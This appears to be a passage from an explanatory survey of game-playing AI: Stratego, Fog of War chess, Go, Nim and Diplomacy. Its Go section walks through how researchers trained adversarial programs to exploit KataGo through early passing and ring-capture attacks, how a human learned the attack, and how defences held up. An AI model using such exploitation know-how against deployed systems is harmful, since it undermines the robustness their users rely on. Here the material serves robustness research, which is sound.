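| Search without the pull towards the move network | 1,733 |

The gain from full search corresponds to scoring about 67% against the move network alone. Without the pull towards the move network's policy, search made the player far worse than no search. The estimated values are accurate only against an opponent who plays like the move network, so a program that relies on them completely learns to beat that opponent instead of others. The belief network also seems to help, but the evidence is weaker because the two versions' margins of error overlap slightly.

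### Results against people

Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* dates the main match to July 2025 and its publication in *Nature* to the 1 October 2026 issue. Ataraxos played Pim Niemeijer of the Netherlands, who has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks ranked first in the world. In 20 games over three weeks, Ataraxos won 15, lost 1 and drew 4, a score of 85% with draws counted as half a win. Top players rarely beat each other by such a wide margin.

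Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against people who attended the 2025 World Championship. Another version played Barrage Stratego, a shorter variant with eight pieces a side in which luck matters more in each game.

| Barrage opponent | World ranking | Version | Won–lost–drawn | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Hangg | 4 | Without search | 29–17–4 | 62% |
| Sébastien Crot | 3 | Without search | 36–12–2 | 74% |
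| Pim Niemeijer | 1 | Without search | 26–21–3 | 55% |
| Pim Niemeijer | 1 | With search | 31–14–5 | 67% |

The same approach set new records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and beat the best existing programs at *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third. Hanabi players all want the same result, so they have no reason to bluff. The method's success at Hanabi suggests that it can handle hidden information in general, and that it learns to bluff only where bluffing is useful.

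### How its bluffs differ from human ones

People who played Ataraxos or studied its games found that it used some familiar bluffs less often than human players do, and used others that they considered far too risky. Its pieces were hard to identify from the way they moved, and its starting arrangements were less predictable than human ones. It often placed strong pieces near the front, Bombs in the third and fourth rows, and the Flag in a back corner, which people find difficult to defend. About two thirds of its arrangements surrounded the Flag with Bombs.

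The agent accepted draws more readily than most people when attacking would have put it at a disadvantage early in the game. When it was losing, it stalled and harassed the opponent for as long as possible, which some players considered rude. They also described it as uncannily lucky, because its gambles kept working and it always seemed to have the right piece in the right place.

One explanation, suggested by Kuhn poker, is that a bluff can look reckless on its own but be sound if the player makes the same move often enough with a strong piece. Human players may have avoided some good bluffs because they remember the ones that failed, or because they find it hard to vary their behaviour in the right proportions. Ataraxos had 163 million games to adjust those proportions. This mixing could also explain its apparent luck, since an opponent who cannot tell strong pieces from weak ones will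 often attack the wrong one.

However, these observations are the impressions of expert players, without counts of how often each kind of bluff occurred or succeeded. They show that Ataraxos plays differently from people, but some of its unfamiliar bluffs could be mistakes that nobody has learned to exploit.

### How hard Ataraxos is to exploit

The match against Niemeijer tested exploitability much better than DeepNash's games on Gravon did. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and use it repeatedly. The games were spread out to give him time to prepare, and he received a $1,000 fee plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. He won only once, even though Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered the arrangement a large handicap for Ataraxos.

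The Barrage results support the same conclusion. Niemeijer scored 45% in 50 games against the version without search, then 33% against a very similar version with search that used the same starting arrangements. Search probably explains the fall, but even after those first 50 games he had not found a weakness large enough to offset it.

Any score above 50% depends on the opponent's mistakes, so Ataraxos's 85% does not measure how close it is to equilibrium. The result shows that Niemeijer makes serious mistakes against Ataraxos and could not find equally serious ones in the program's play. This is strong evidence that people cannot easily exploit the program, but weaker evidence that a trained exploiter, like those in Street Fighter, would also fail.

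The code is public, so researchers could train an exploiter against Ataraxos, as they could against the Generals.io agent. They could start with the move network without search, which would take the least compute. The Ataraxos game archive has recordings of all 20 games against Niemeijer.

Ataraxos and DeepNash never played each other. Sokota and colleagues proposed a match and offered to build whatever it required, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked. The indirect comparison strongly favours Ataraxos. At the 2023 championship, DeepNash lost to Niemeijer and scored 68% in its demonstration games. Two years later, Ataraxos scored 95% against a different group of players. Results against other programs do not help rank the two, because both win nearly every game.

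### Fog of War chess

Obscuro, a different kind of program, has reached a superhuman level in Fog of War chess, in which players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. Zhang and Sandholm (2025) describe it in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*. In the March 2026 version of the paper, Obscuro scored 85.1% over 1,000 games against the previous best program. It was also stronger than human players over 120 games, some of them against the world's top-ranked player.

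Obscuro relies on search much more than on learning. It keeps a list of all the positions consistent with its observations, often up to a million, and samples a few hundred on each turn. It builds a small game from these positions, computes an approximate equilibrium using a form of counterfactual regret minimisation, and extends the most relevant lines of play. Stockfish, an engine for ordinary chess, evaluates the new positions, so Obscuro does not need a network trained by self-play.

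Deciding which positions to include is difficult because a player's best move depends on what the opponent believes, which depends on what the opponent thinks the player believes, and so on. Following this chain to the end can connect 10^18 positions, compared with about 1.6 million in two-player Texas hold'em. Obscuro cuts the chain short by dropping a position if it can deduce that the opponent knows Obscuro has ruled that position out. This can occasionally remove a position that matters, so the method has no general guarantee, but Zhang and Sandholm report that it works well in practice.

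Some earlier programs for chess with hidden pieces assumed that the opponent could see the whole board. They had no reason to bluff, because nobody can mislead an opponent who sees everything. Obscuro does bluff, but it randomises less than the equilibrium it computes. It chooses among at most three moves, and chooses at random only when it calculates that this is safe. Limiting the randomness made it noticeably stronger, perhaps because the equilibrium of a small, sampled game gives some probability to moves that are bad in the real game.

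## Go and Nim: players that win and still miss the best move

In Stratego, the value of a move depends on what the opponent believes about the hidden pieces. Go and Nim have no hidden information and no chance, so every position has a correct value under perfect play. Test 1 (choosing the action of highest true value) therefore applies directly. A position is winning if at least one move leaves the opponent in a losing position, and losing if no move does. A player fails the test by making a move from a winning position that leaves the opponent in a winning position.

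Go has about 10^172 possible positions, far too many to calculate the value of each, so researchers have to look for positions where a program's mistake is obvious. In Nim, a simple formula gives the value of every position and identifies every winning move. Programs trained in much the same way have made serious mistakes in both games.

### How AlphaZero learns

The training method comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). It starts from random play with only the rules of the game. Training repeats four steps:

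1. A neural network takes a position and outputs a probability *p* for each move and an estimate *v* of the final result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.
2. Before each move, the program runs a series of simulations, known as a tree search. Each simulation follows a line of play until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program updates the average value of every move along the line.
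3. The program plays both sides of a game, favouring the moves that the simulations tried most often. It records those proportions, π, and the final result, *z*.
4. Training adjusts the network's weights to bring *v* closer to *z* and *p* closer to π. The updated network then plays the next games.

The quantity that step 4 reduces is:

loss = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*) + *c*‖θ‖²

If the network predicted 0.2 and the program won, the first term is 0.64, and training raises the prediction. If the network gives a move a probability of 20% but the search tries it in 60% of simulations, the middle term pushes that probability up. The last term discourages large weights θ.

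The search has to divide its simulations between moves that look good and moves it has hardly tried. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, give a common form of the rule, in which each simulation picks the move with the highest score:

score(*a*) = *Q*(*a*) + *c* · *p*(*a*) · √(total visits) / (1 + visits to *a*)

*Q* is the move's average value so far, and the constant *c* sets how much the search explores. Suppose *c* is 1 and the search has run 99 simulations. Move A has a probability of 60%, 80 visits and an average value of 0.10, so its score is 0.17. Move B has a probability of 30%, 19 visits and an average value of 0.05, so its score is 0.20 and the next simulation tries it. An untried move with a probability of 0.1% and a starting value of 0 scores only 0.01. If the better moves keep averaging about 0.1, the search won't try this one until it has run more than 10,000 simulations.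 A good move can therefore go untried for a long time if the network gives it too low a probability.

AlphaZero reached a superhuman level in all three games within 24 hours. It lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, although it examined about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. But both of the network's training targets can be wrong. The result *z* comes from a game between two imperfect players, and the proportions π come from a search that relies on the network's own outputs. Training improves the network only while the search finds better moves than the network would alone.

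### A weak player that beats KataGo

KataGo, developed mainly by David Wu, learns by an improved version of this loop. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary also had a network and a tree search, but it learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it started to win.

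The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It needed 0.13% of KataGo's training compute and won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

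Repeating the attack on the patched version produced a different kind of adversary, which also beats the unpatched KataGo. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new adversary lets KataGo build a large ring of stones around some of the adversary's own, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

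| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (network only) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary used 600 simulations per move throughout. KataGo is much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 simulations per move, and with 10 million it takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. More search helps KataGo, but not enough to make the attack fail.

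KataGo could have avoided the loss by capturing the stones inside the ring before the adversary closed in. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) judge in a follow-up study, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, that an amateur would get this right virtually every time. KataGo therefore fails test 1 in these positions, even though nobody can calculate their exact values. It also fails test 3 (being unexploitable). If a win counts 1 and a loss −1, the adversary averages about 0.95 a game against KataGo with 4,096 simulations. The value of the game is 0 if each player takes each colour equally often, so KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.95 out of a possible 1.

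The adversary is a poor Go player. It loses to amateurs but beats KataGo, which beats everyone else, so the three form a cycle. The spinning-top picture of games suggests that such cycles should become rare as players get stronger, but this one includes a program near the top and one near the bottom.

People can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, learned it from the adversary's game records and played without a computer's help. On a public server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo player run by someone outside the team. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. Other people have since beaten several other leading Go programs in the same way, so the weakness is not unique to KataGo.

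### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its self-play training so that a small share of games, at first 0.08%, started with the ring attack already under way. The original adversary soon stopped working, and won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network that used just 32 simulations per move. After further training against the defended networks, the adversary won 47% of games against the same network using 4,096 simulations per move.

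Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. For the second defence, they ran nine rounds of training, each time training an adversary against the program and then the program against that adversary. For the third, they trained a new program with a vision transformer, a network that can compare distant parts of the board directly. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, and its developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local way of judging groups that fails on large ones.

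The researchers trained new adversaries against each defended program. The last column below includes the training of any earlier adversary that the new one started from.

| Program | Simulations per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
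| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of training | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds of training | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of training | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

All but one of these adversaries used some form of the ring attack. The exception, which won 91% of games against the December 2023 network, got KataGo to give away two stones. A rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped KataGo from recapturing, which brought a dead group of the adversary's stones back to life.

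The vision transformer result shows that convolutional networks are not the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an opponent with the same strength and habits gives a program little reason to explore unusual positions. The program had received little training, and training the adversary took more than four times as much compute in total. The adversary's extra training against this one opponent took about 73% as much compute as training the program.

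### Average strength and the worst case

On test 3, KataGo's defenders can fairly reply that Wu built it to play strong Go, not to withstand an opponent trained only to beat it. Tseng and colleagues agree that nobody had designed the original networks to be robust against such an opponent.

The reply is weaker for test 1, because allowing the capture of a group that KataGo could easily have saved is a bad move whatever the goal of training. The reply also does not apply to the program from the nine-round experiment, whose designers accepted weaker ordinary play to make it more robust. The original KataGo beat that program in 66% of games, yet new adversaries could still exploit the program.

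The defences did increase the computation needed for an attack. One adversary trained from an early starting point won 81% of games against the nine-round program with 512 simulations per move, but only 4% with 4,096. Its training stalled at that level, whereas the original adversary had quickly learned to beat the original KataGo at higher simulation counts. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that much more training of this kind could make exploiting KataGo require too much computation to be practical.

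In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the defences. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest finding ways to generate many different attacks with less compute. They also suggest methods designed to approach an equilibrium, such as those behind PSRO and DeepNash, but did not test them in Go. The most recent KataGo network in their experiments dates from May 2024, so the results do not show how easy it would be to exploit a current one.

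### Nim and its formula

Nim is played with several heaps of counters. Two players take turns, removing as many counters as they like from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. To find the nim-sum of a position, write the heap sizes in binary and look at each column. A column with an odd number of 1s gives 1, and a column with an even number gives 0. For heaps of 1, 3 and 5:

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
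|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The nim-sum is 111 in binary, or 7. The player to move can win whenever the nim-sum is not 0, by making it 0. Here that means changing every binary digit of one heap's size. The heap of 5 (101) becomes 2 (010), so the player removes three counters and leaves 1, 3 and 2. No other move makes the nim-sum 0, because the same change would turn the 1 into a 6 or the 3 into a 4, and players cannot add counters.

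After that, the opponent has to change exactly one heap, which changes at least one column and makes the nim-sum nonzero. The first player can always return it to 0, and by doing so every turn will take the last counter.

### From five heaps to seven

Zhou and Riis built an AlphaZero-style program for Nim and trained it separately on three boards. They then compared its value estimates with the formula, counting an estimate as correct if it identified the winning side. The first row covers every position, and the other two cover random samples of 10,000 positions.

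| Starting heaps | Possible positions | Accuracy of the value estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 3,840 | About 90% |
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 | 46,080 | Above 60% |
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 | 645,120 | About 50%, the same as guessing |

The network's choice of moves also got worse. It was much better than random with five heaps but almost no different from random with seven. The seven-heap game starts with three winning moves, one of which is to take 7 counters from the heap of 11. A search of more than 4 million simulations gave that move only about 1% of the visits.

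Even the five-heap program missed some winning moves. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take 7 from the heap of 9, but the network gave a probability of 97.4% to taking 8. The value estimate correctly showed that taking 8 would lose, but the search did not find the right move. The published percentages imply that the search visited the winning move once in the first 65,536 simulations and about nine times in more than 4 million. Search did correct some other mistakes. In one six-heap position, the four moves to which the network gave the highest probabilities all lost, but after 4 million simulations the winning move had 99.1% of the visits.

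Nim is hard for neural networks because each binary digit of the nim-sum is a parity, which depends on whether the number of 1s in a column is odd or even. Changing any one digit in the column reverses the answer. If one digit is hidden and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the others give no clue to the answer. In Go or chess, someone who can see most of the board can usually make a good guess about who is winning. Nim gives a network few such partial patterns to learn from.

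Self-play makes the problem worse. Early games are full of mistakes, so many positions get the wrong label, and parity is especially hard to learn from wrong labels. The resulting network guides the search badly, and the search then produces poor targets for the next network.

Zhou and Riis tested this explanation in two controlled experiments. In the first, they replaced the network in the five-heap game with lookup tables, which store each position separately and do not need to find a pattern. The tables chose the right move about 80% of the time, about twice as often as the network, but were no better at judging who was winning. They also still made many mistakes in choosing moves, which the network's difficulty with parity cannot explain.

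In the second experiment, each player could take counters only from certain heaps. The best strategy in this game is to take one counter at a time, and the network learned it within ten rounds of training. This is weaker evidence because the new game is much simpler. Zhou and Riis also tested only one type of network, with 50 to 100 simulations per move during training, and they say they did not set out to prove that AlphaZero-style programs can never master Nim. Queen Mary University of London's announcement, *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026), describes the work as mapping where current methods struggle, without diminishing their success in chess and Go.

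### Champions and experts

Zhou and Riis distinguish two levels of mastery. A champion gets the best possible result against any opponent from the normal starting position, often by steering the game towards positions it knows. An expert chooses a best move in every position that legal play can reach, so only an expert passes test 1 in all of them.

Their example is a Nim board with one heap of 2 and 100 heaps of 1. The winning first move is to take the whole heap of 2. After that, each turn removes one heap of 1, so the first player is certain to take the last one. A program can therefore become a champion at this game by memorising one move. An expert must also know what to do when the heap of 2 remains with, say, 57 heaps of 1. The right move is then to take one counter from the heap of 2, but with 58 heaps of 1 it is to take both. The player therefore has to work out whether the number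 of heaps of 1 is odd or even.

By this definition KataGo is not even a champion, because it loses to the adversary from an empty board. The Nim programs' ratings do not show that the programs are champions either, because Zhou and Riis rated each program against its own earlier versions. A program can improve on those versions without being able to beat every opponent.

They also tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero, on a chess position built to work like a small game of Nim. Its network gave 50.4% to a losing pawn move, though the search found the winning one almost immediately. In a position from a real game, the search missed a forced checkmate in five moves even after examining more than a million positions.

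Other games with exact solutions show the same gap between strong and perfect play. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and compared their moves with a perfect solver's. In 60 games of self-play, 78.5% of the moves were correct, but every game contained a mistake, usually within the first few moves. In positions reached by random play, only 59% of the moves were correct.

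They also studied Chomp, in which players take turns choosing a square on a grid and removing it along with everything below and to the right. Whoever takes the top-left square loses. The programs played perfectly in the sample games on square boards, but on 9 × 10 and 10 × 11 boards they matched the solver on only 61% and 47% of moves. Square boards have an easy winning strategy. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the top-left corner, which leaves one row and one column of equal length, and then answers each move in one with the same move in the other. The programs' success on square boards may therefore be champion play that does not carry over to other boards.

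### Showing the network the previous position

The rules of Nim do not depend on earlier moves, but *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (Riis, 2024) shows that knowing the previous position can still make the calculation easier. Suppose a player leaves heaps of 1, 3 and 2, which have a nim-sum of 0, and the opponent reduces the 3 to 1. Because the previous nim-sum was 0, the player can calculate the new one from the changed heap alone, without adding up the whole board. Comparing the binary digits of 3 (11) and 1 (01) gives 2 (10), so the player needs a move that makes the same change to the digits, which is to remove the heap of 2.

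Riis trained networks on a million examples of this task with 20 heaps. A network that saw only the current position had low accuracy, and *NIM*, Queen Mary University of London's online demonstration of the work, describes it as staying near chance. A network that also saw the previous position learned to restore the nim-sum to 0.

The shortcut works only if the previous nim-sum was 0, so it cannot find the first winning move from an arbitrary position. The networks also learned from a teacher's correct answers, and Riis leaves open whether networks would discover the method through self-play. The accompanying proof that a network cannot play perfect Nim on boards of every size from the current position alone covers only a restricted class of shallow networks with coarse numerical precision, which excludes ordinary networks.

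Extra input did not help in Chomp. When Kong and colleagues gave their self-play programs several recent positions, accuracy fell to 48% on the 9 × 10 board and stayed about the same, at 46%, on the 10 × 11 board. Training on the solver's correct moves raised accuracy to 95% and 100%. This suggests that self-play did not provide good enough training targets, but using a solver's moves requires someone to have solved the game already.

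### Putting a number on a bad move

The tests so far count how often a player chooses correctly. Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, instead measure how much each choice costs. They define an action's rational value loss as:

loss(*a*, *s*) = *Q**(*s*, *a*°) − *Q**(*s*, *a*)

*Q** is the true expected return from taking an action in situation *s* and acting optimally afterwards, and *a*° is the best action available. A perfectly rational action has a loss of 0.

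Suppose the heaps are 1, 3 and 5, and a win is worth 1 and a defeat 0. Reducing the 5 to 2 wins with perfect play, so its loss is 1 − 1 = 0. If the player takes the whole heap of 5 instead, the opponent can win by reducing the 3 to 1. Taking the 5 is therefore worth 0, and its loss is 1 − 0 = 1. In a position that is already lost, every move is worth 0, so every move has a loss of 0.

Qian and colleagues define the rational risk gap as the difference between an agent's total expected loss over an episode in deployment and the average of that total in training. A Nim champion might have almost no loss in training, where every game starts from the same board, but a large loss in deployment if games start from unfamiliar positions. The researchers prove an upper limit on the gap. One part of the limit depends on how much the environment changes between training and deployment, and another on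 how well the agent's learning generalises from a limited number of episodes.

They tested the theory on two small single-agent problems: Taxi, in which a taxi collects and delivers a passenger on a grid, and Cliff Walking, in which the agent must reach a goal without stepping off a cliff. The environment sometimes replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one during training, but not in deployment. The gap grew as replacements became more frequent. With replacements in 10% of steps, a penalty on large network weights, at its best setting, reduced the average gap from 35 to 15 in Taxi and from 207 to 150 in Cliff Walking. Varying the environment during training also reduced the gap.

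These results agree with the theory's predictions, but the evidence is limited. Each method had only five runs, and the unmodified Taxi agent's results varied widely. Some penalty strengths made almost no difference in Cliff Walking. A small gap also does not mean that an agent acts well, since an agent that makes equally serious mistakes in training and deployment has a gap of 0.

In most problems the true values are unknown, so Qian and colleagues offer a version that uses estimated values and is only as accurate as those estimates. If an agent wrongly rates every Nim move at 0.5, its estimated loss for taking the heap of 5 is 0, when the true loss is 1. Something close to this happened with seven heaps, where the value network's estimates barely distinguished winning moves from losing ones.

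The measure was also developed for a single agent, and Qian and colleagues leave its use with several agents to future work. As in matching pennies, a move's true value can depend on the opponent. Suppose the opponent in Nim always takes one counter from the largest heap. If the player takes the whole heap of 5, leaving heaps of 1 and 3, the opponent leaves 1 and 2. The player can then leave 1 and 1, and will take the last counter. The move has a loss of 0 against this opponent, but a loss of 1 against a perfect one. Perfect play is a natural standard for calculating loss in Nim, but games with several players or shared interests may have no single standard of perfect play.

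## Diplomacy: equilibrium play among people who expect something else

The guarantee of equilibrium play holds only in two-player zero-sum games, a limit that researchers at Meta encountered with the board game Diplomacy. Their self-taught program beat top human players in a two-player version but ranked 32nd out of 43 in the full seven-player game.

### Which side of the road

Two drivers meet on a narrow road. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass safely and each gets 1. Otherwise they collide and each gets −1.

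| | Second driver keeps left | Second driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| First driver keeps left | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| First driver keeps right | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |

Keeping left is an equilibrium if both drivers do it, and so is keeping right. In a two-player zero-sum game, a policy from one equilibrium works just as well against a policy from another. But if one driver keeps left and the other keeps right, they collide, and the payoff table gives them no reason to prefer either side. Albrecht and colleagues' game with options A and B has a similar problem. Game theorists call the question of which equilibrium the players reach "equilibrium selection".

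Preparing for the worst case doesn't help. The policy with the best guarantee is to choose a side at random. It scores 0 on average whatever the other driver does, but on a real road it would cause a collision half the time.

With a third player, the guarantee no longer holds, even if the payoffs still sum to zero. Suppose three players each lay down a coin, and a player whose coin differs from the other two pays each of them 1. If all three choose at random, each averages 0 and nobody can gain by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium. But if two of them switch to always playing heads while the third keeps choosing at random, the third loses an average of 1 per game and the other two gain 0.5 each. Von Neumann's theorem covers games with a single opponent, so it doesn't rule out losses to two opponents whose choices combine against a player.

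### The rules of no-press Diplomacy

The board shows Europe before the First World War. It has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres. Each of the seven players starts with three or four centres and one unit for each, and a player who controls 18 centres wins. On each turn, the players secretly write an order for each of their units, then reveal all the orders at once. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province, support another unit or carry an army across water.

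An attack needs more support than the defence, so players rarely get far without help. They can support each other's units, but a support order works only if it matches the other unit's order exactly. Two players who want to attack a third therefore have to agree on which of them attacks and which supports. Either arrangement would work, just as people can drive on the left or the right, but the plan fails if both players attack or both support.

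In the no-press version, players cannot exchange messages. They signal through their orders instead, for example by supporting a neighbour's unit that is in no danger.

If nobody wins outright, a common scoring system squares each player's number of centres and divides the result by the sum of all players' squares. A player with 10 centres, against opponents with 8, 6, 5 and 5, scores 100/250, or 40%. The scores always add up to 100%, so, as in the game with three coins, players can gain only at others' expense, but some can gain together. Seven equally good players average 14.3% each.

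### DORA

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program, DORA, entirely by self-play, starting from randomly initialised networks. A player often has more than 10^20 possible sets of orders in a turn, so DORA cannot consider them all. One network proposes plausible sets for each player, and another estimates the value of the positions they lead to. DORA then computes an approximate equilibrium among the proposals, using regret totals like those in counterfactual regret minimisation.

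DORA uses a version of the double oracle algorithm to find orders that the network has missed. It looks for better responses by taking its best proposals and changing only the orders of units near one location. In one game against a person, only two of Austria's more than 4 million possible sets of orders could trap a French army. People found them quickly. The program had not considered either, but the finished version of DORA did.

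In the two-player version, France against Austria, DORA played five highly ranked players who had first played as many practice games as they wanted. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73% in 13 games as France, which is much harder to play. Adjusted for luck, its overall score was 78%. Like KataGo, DORA was superhuman but exploitable. A program trained only to beat it won 90.5% of games, or 85.8% when DORA also searched for extra orders during play.

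In the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues put one copy of an agent among six copies of another. SearchBot, an earlier program, learned from human games and then improved its choices by looking one turn ahead. The "human-started agent" in the table began with networks trained on human games and then learned by self-play.

| One copy of | Six copies of | Average score of the single agent |
|---|---|---|
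| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | Human-started agent | 2.2% |
| Human-started agent | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-started agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |

SearchBot was almost wiped out among six copies of DORA, so DORA was not simply weak. The last two rows are even more informative, because those agents differed only in the random seed of their training runs, yet each scored far below 14.3% among copies of the other. Each run of DORA most likely developed its own conventions about whom to support and when. The laser tag agents that fitted only their training partners had a similar problem.

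Starting from human play did not fully prevent this. More self-play made the human-started agent worse at playing with agents that had learned from people. Its score against SearchBot fell from 36.3% after 50,000 training updates to 28.4% after 300,000.

### A pull towards human play

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, give the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which has to follow the conventions of human drivers and not a solution that it found by self-play. Copying people is not enough either, because networks that only imitate experts tend to play worse than the experts do. Jacob and colleagues therefore combined the two goals in one objective:

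*U*(π) = *u*(π, others' policies) − λ KL(π, τ)

Here *u* is the expected payoff and τ is the "anchor policy", a network trained to predict what people do. A similar penalty stopped the cycling in rock-paper-scissors, but it pulled players towards random or past play. In Diplomacy, the pull towards human play also helps determine which equilibrium the players reach.

In the driving game, for example, suppose the anchor policy keeps right 90% of the time and two copies of a learner train together with this objective.

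| λ | Where training can settle |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | Almost always right, or almost always left |
| 0.5 | Right 99.8% of the time |
| 10 | Right 91% of the time |

At a small λ, payoffs outweigh the human model, and two learners who start on the left stay there because a driver who switched alone would crash. At λ = 0.5, the pull toward the human model is strong enough to rule out the left-hand equilibrium, but the learners still avoid nearly all of the model's mistakes because of the payoffs. At a large λ, the learners copy the model closely and keep driving on the wrong side about 9% of the time.

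*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) builds this objective into self-play to train a program called Diplodocus. When planning a turn, Diplodocus models the other players with a range of λ values, from 0.1 for close followers of human habits to 0.0001 for players who care almost entirely about their score. After the opening turn, it chooses its own orders with the lowest value. Its plans therefore account for others following human conventions, but it can depart from those conventions when that improves its score.

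The anchor policy stays fixed throughout training, so it cannot drift with the learner. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) uses a fixed human anchor for the same reason in the cooperative card game Hanabi.

### The 2022 tournament

Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. The High version trained with λ values of at least 0.01, and the Low version with values down to 0.0001. They also entered BRBot, which had learned a best response to the human imitation model, and DORA.

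Each game had six people and one program, all anonymous. The people knew that one player was a program but not which one, and they received an hourly wage so that they had no financial reason to collude. The Elo-based ranking covers the 39 people and four programs that played at least five games. The margins are one standard error.

| Player | Rank | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4 | 50 |
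| Highest-ranked person | 2 | 25% ± 6 | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4 | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4 | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3 | 50 |

The error margins are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, or even than BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is nearly three standard errors, which is much more convincing. The contractor running the tournament ended some of the first 80 or so games too early, which adds some uncertainty to all the results.

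BRBot was trained to do well on test 2 (playing a best response to the opponents actually met), using the imitation model in place of people. In games among programs it scored 18%, compared with 28% and 29% for the two versions of Diplodocus. The designers suggest that BRBot had learned to exploit blunders that the imitation model makes and people usually don't.

Three expert players reviewed games without knowing which program had played them. All of them chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program and as the one they would most like to work with. But they disagreed sharply about the Low version, which one called exceptional and another called very weak. They agreed that DORA was poor. One said it seemed to predict people's actions poorly and failed to account for their desire for revenge.

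Although Diplodocus was designed to stay close to human play, it found strategies that experienced players avoid. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Meta's Diplomacy programs, told Dharna and colleagues that Diplodocus often played Germany as a naval power in the early game. Fleets could not protect Germany's border with France, but most players controlling France did not attack there because a German navy did not seem to threaten them.

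In another game, Diplodocus moved into one of Zijlstra's home centres, then made peace by repeatedly supporting his units when they did not need it. Once he lowered his guard, it launched a crippling attack. The trick relied on him following the human convention of treating such supports as an offer of friendship.

Zijlstra still doesn't use the full German opening. He thinks it might raise his average score, but he dislikes risking a game in which he would otherwise do well. This choice is reasonable if he values consistent results as well as a high average, which is a different goal from the one Diplodocus was trained for.

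### Cicero and the language models

Conventions matter even more when players exchange messages, because a program that invented its own language in self-play could not negotiate with people in English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (*Science*, December 2022), describes Cicero, Meta's program for the version with messages. Its planning module learned through self-play that favoured human-like behaviour, and it also uses conversations to predict what other players will do. A language model turns the plan into messages, and filters remove those that make no sense, contradict the plan or would hurt Cicero's position.

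Cicero played 40 games in an online league whose players did not know it was a program. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game.

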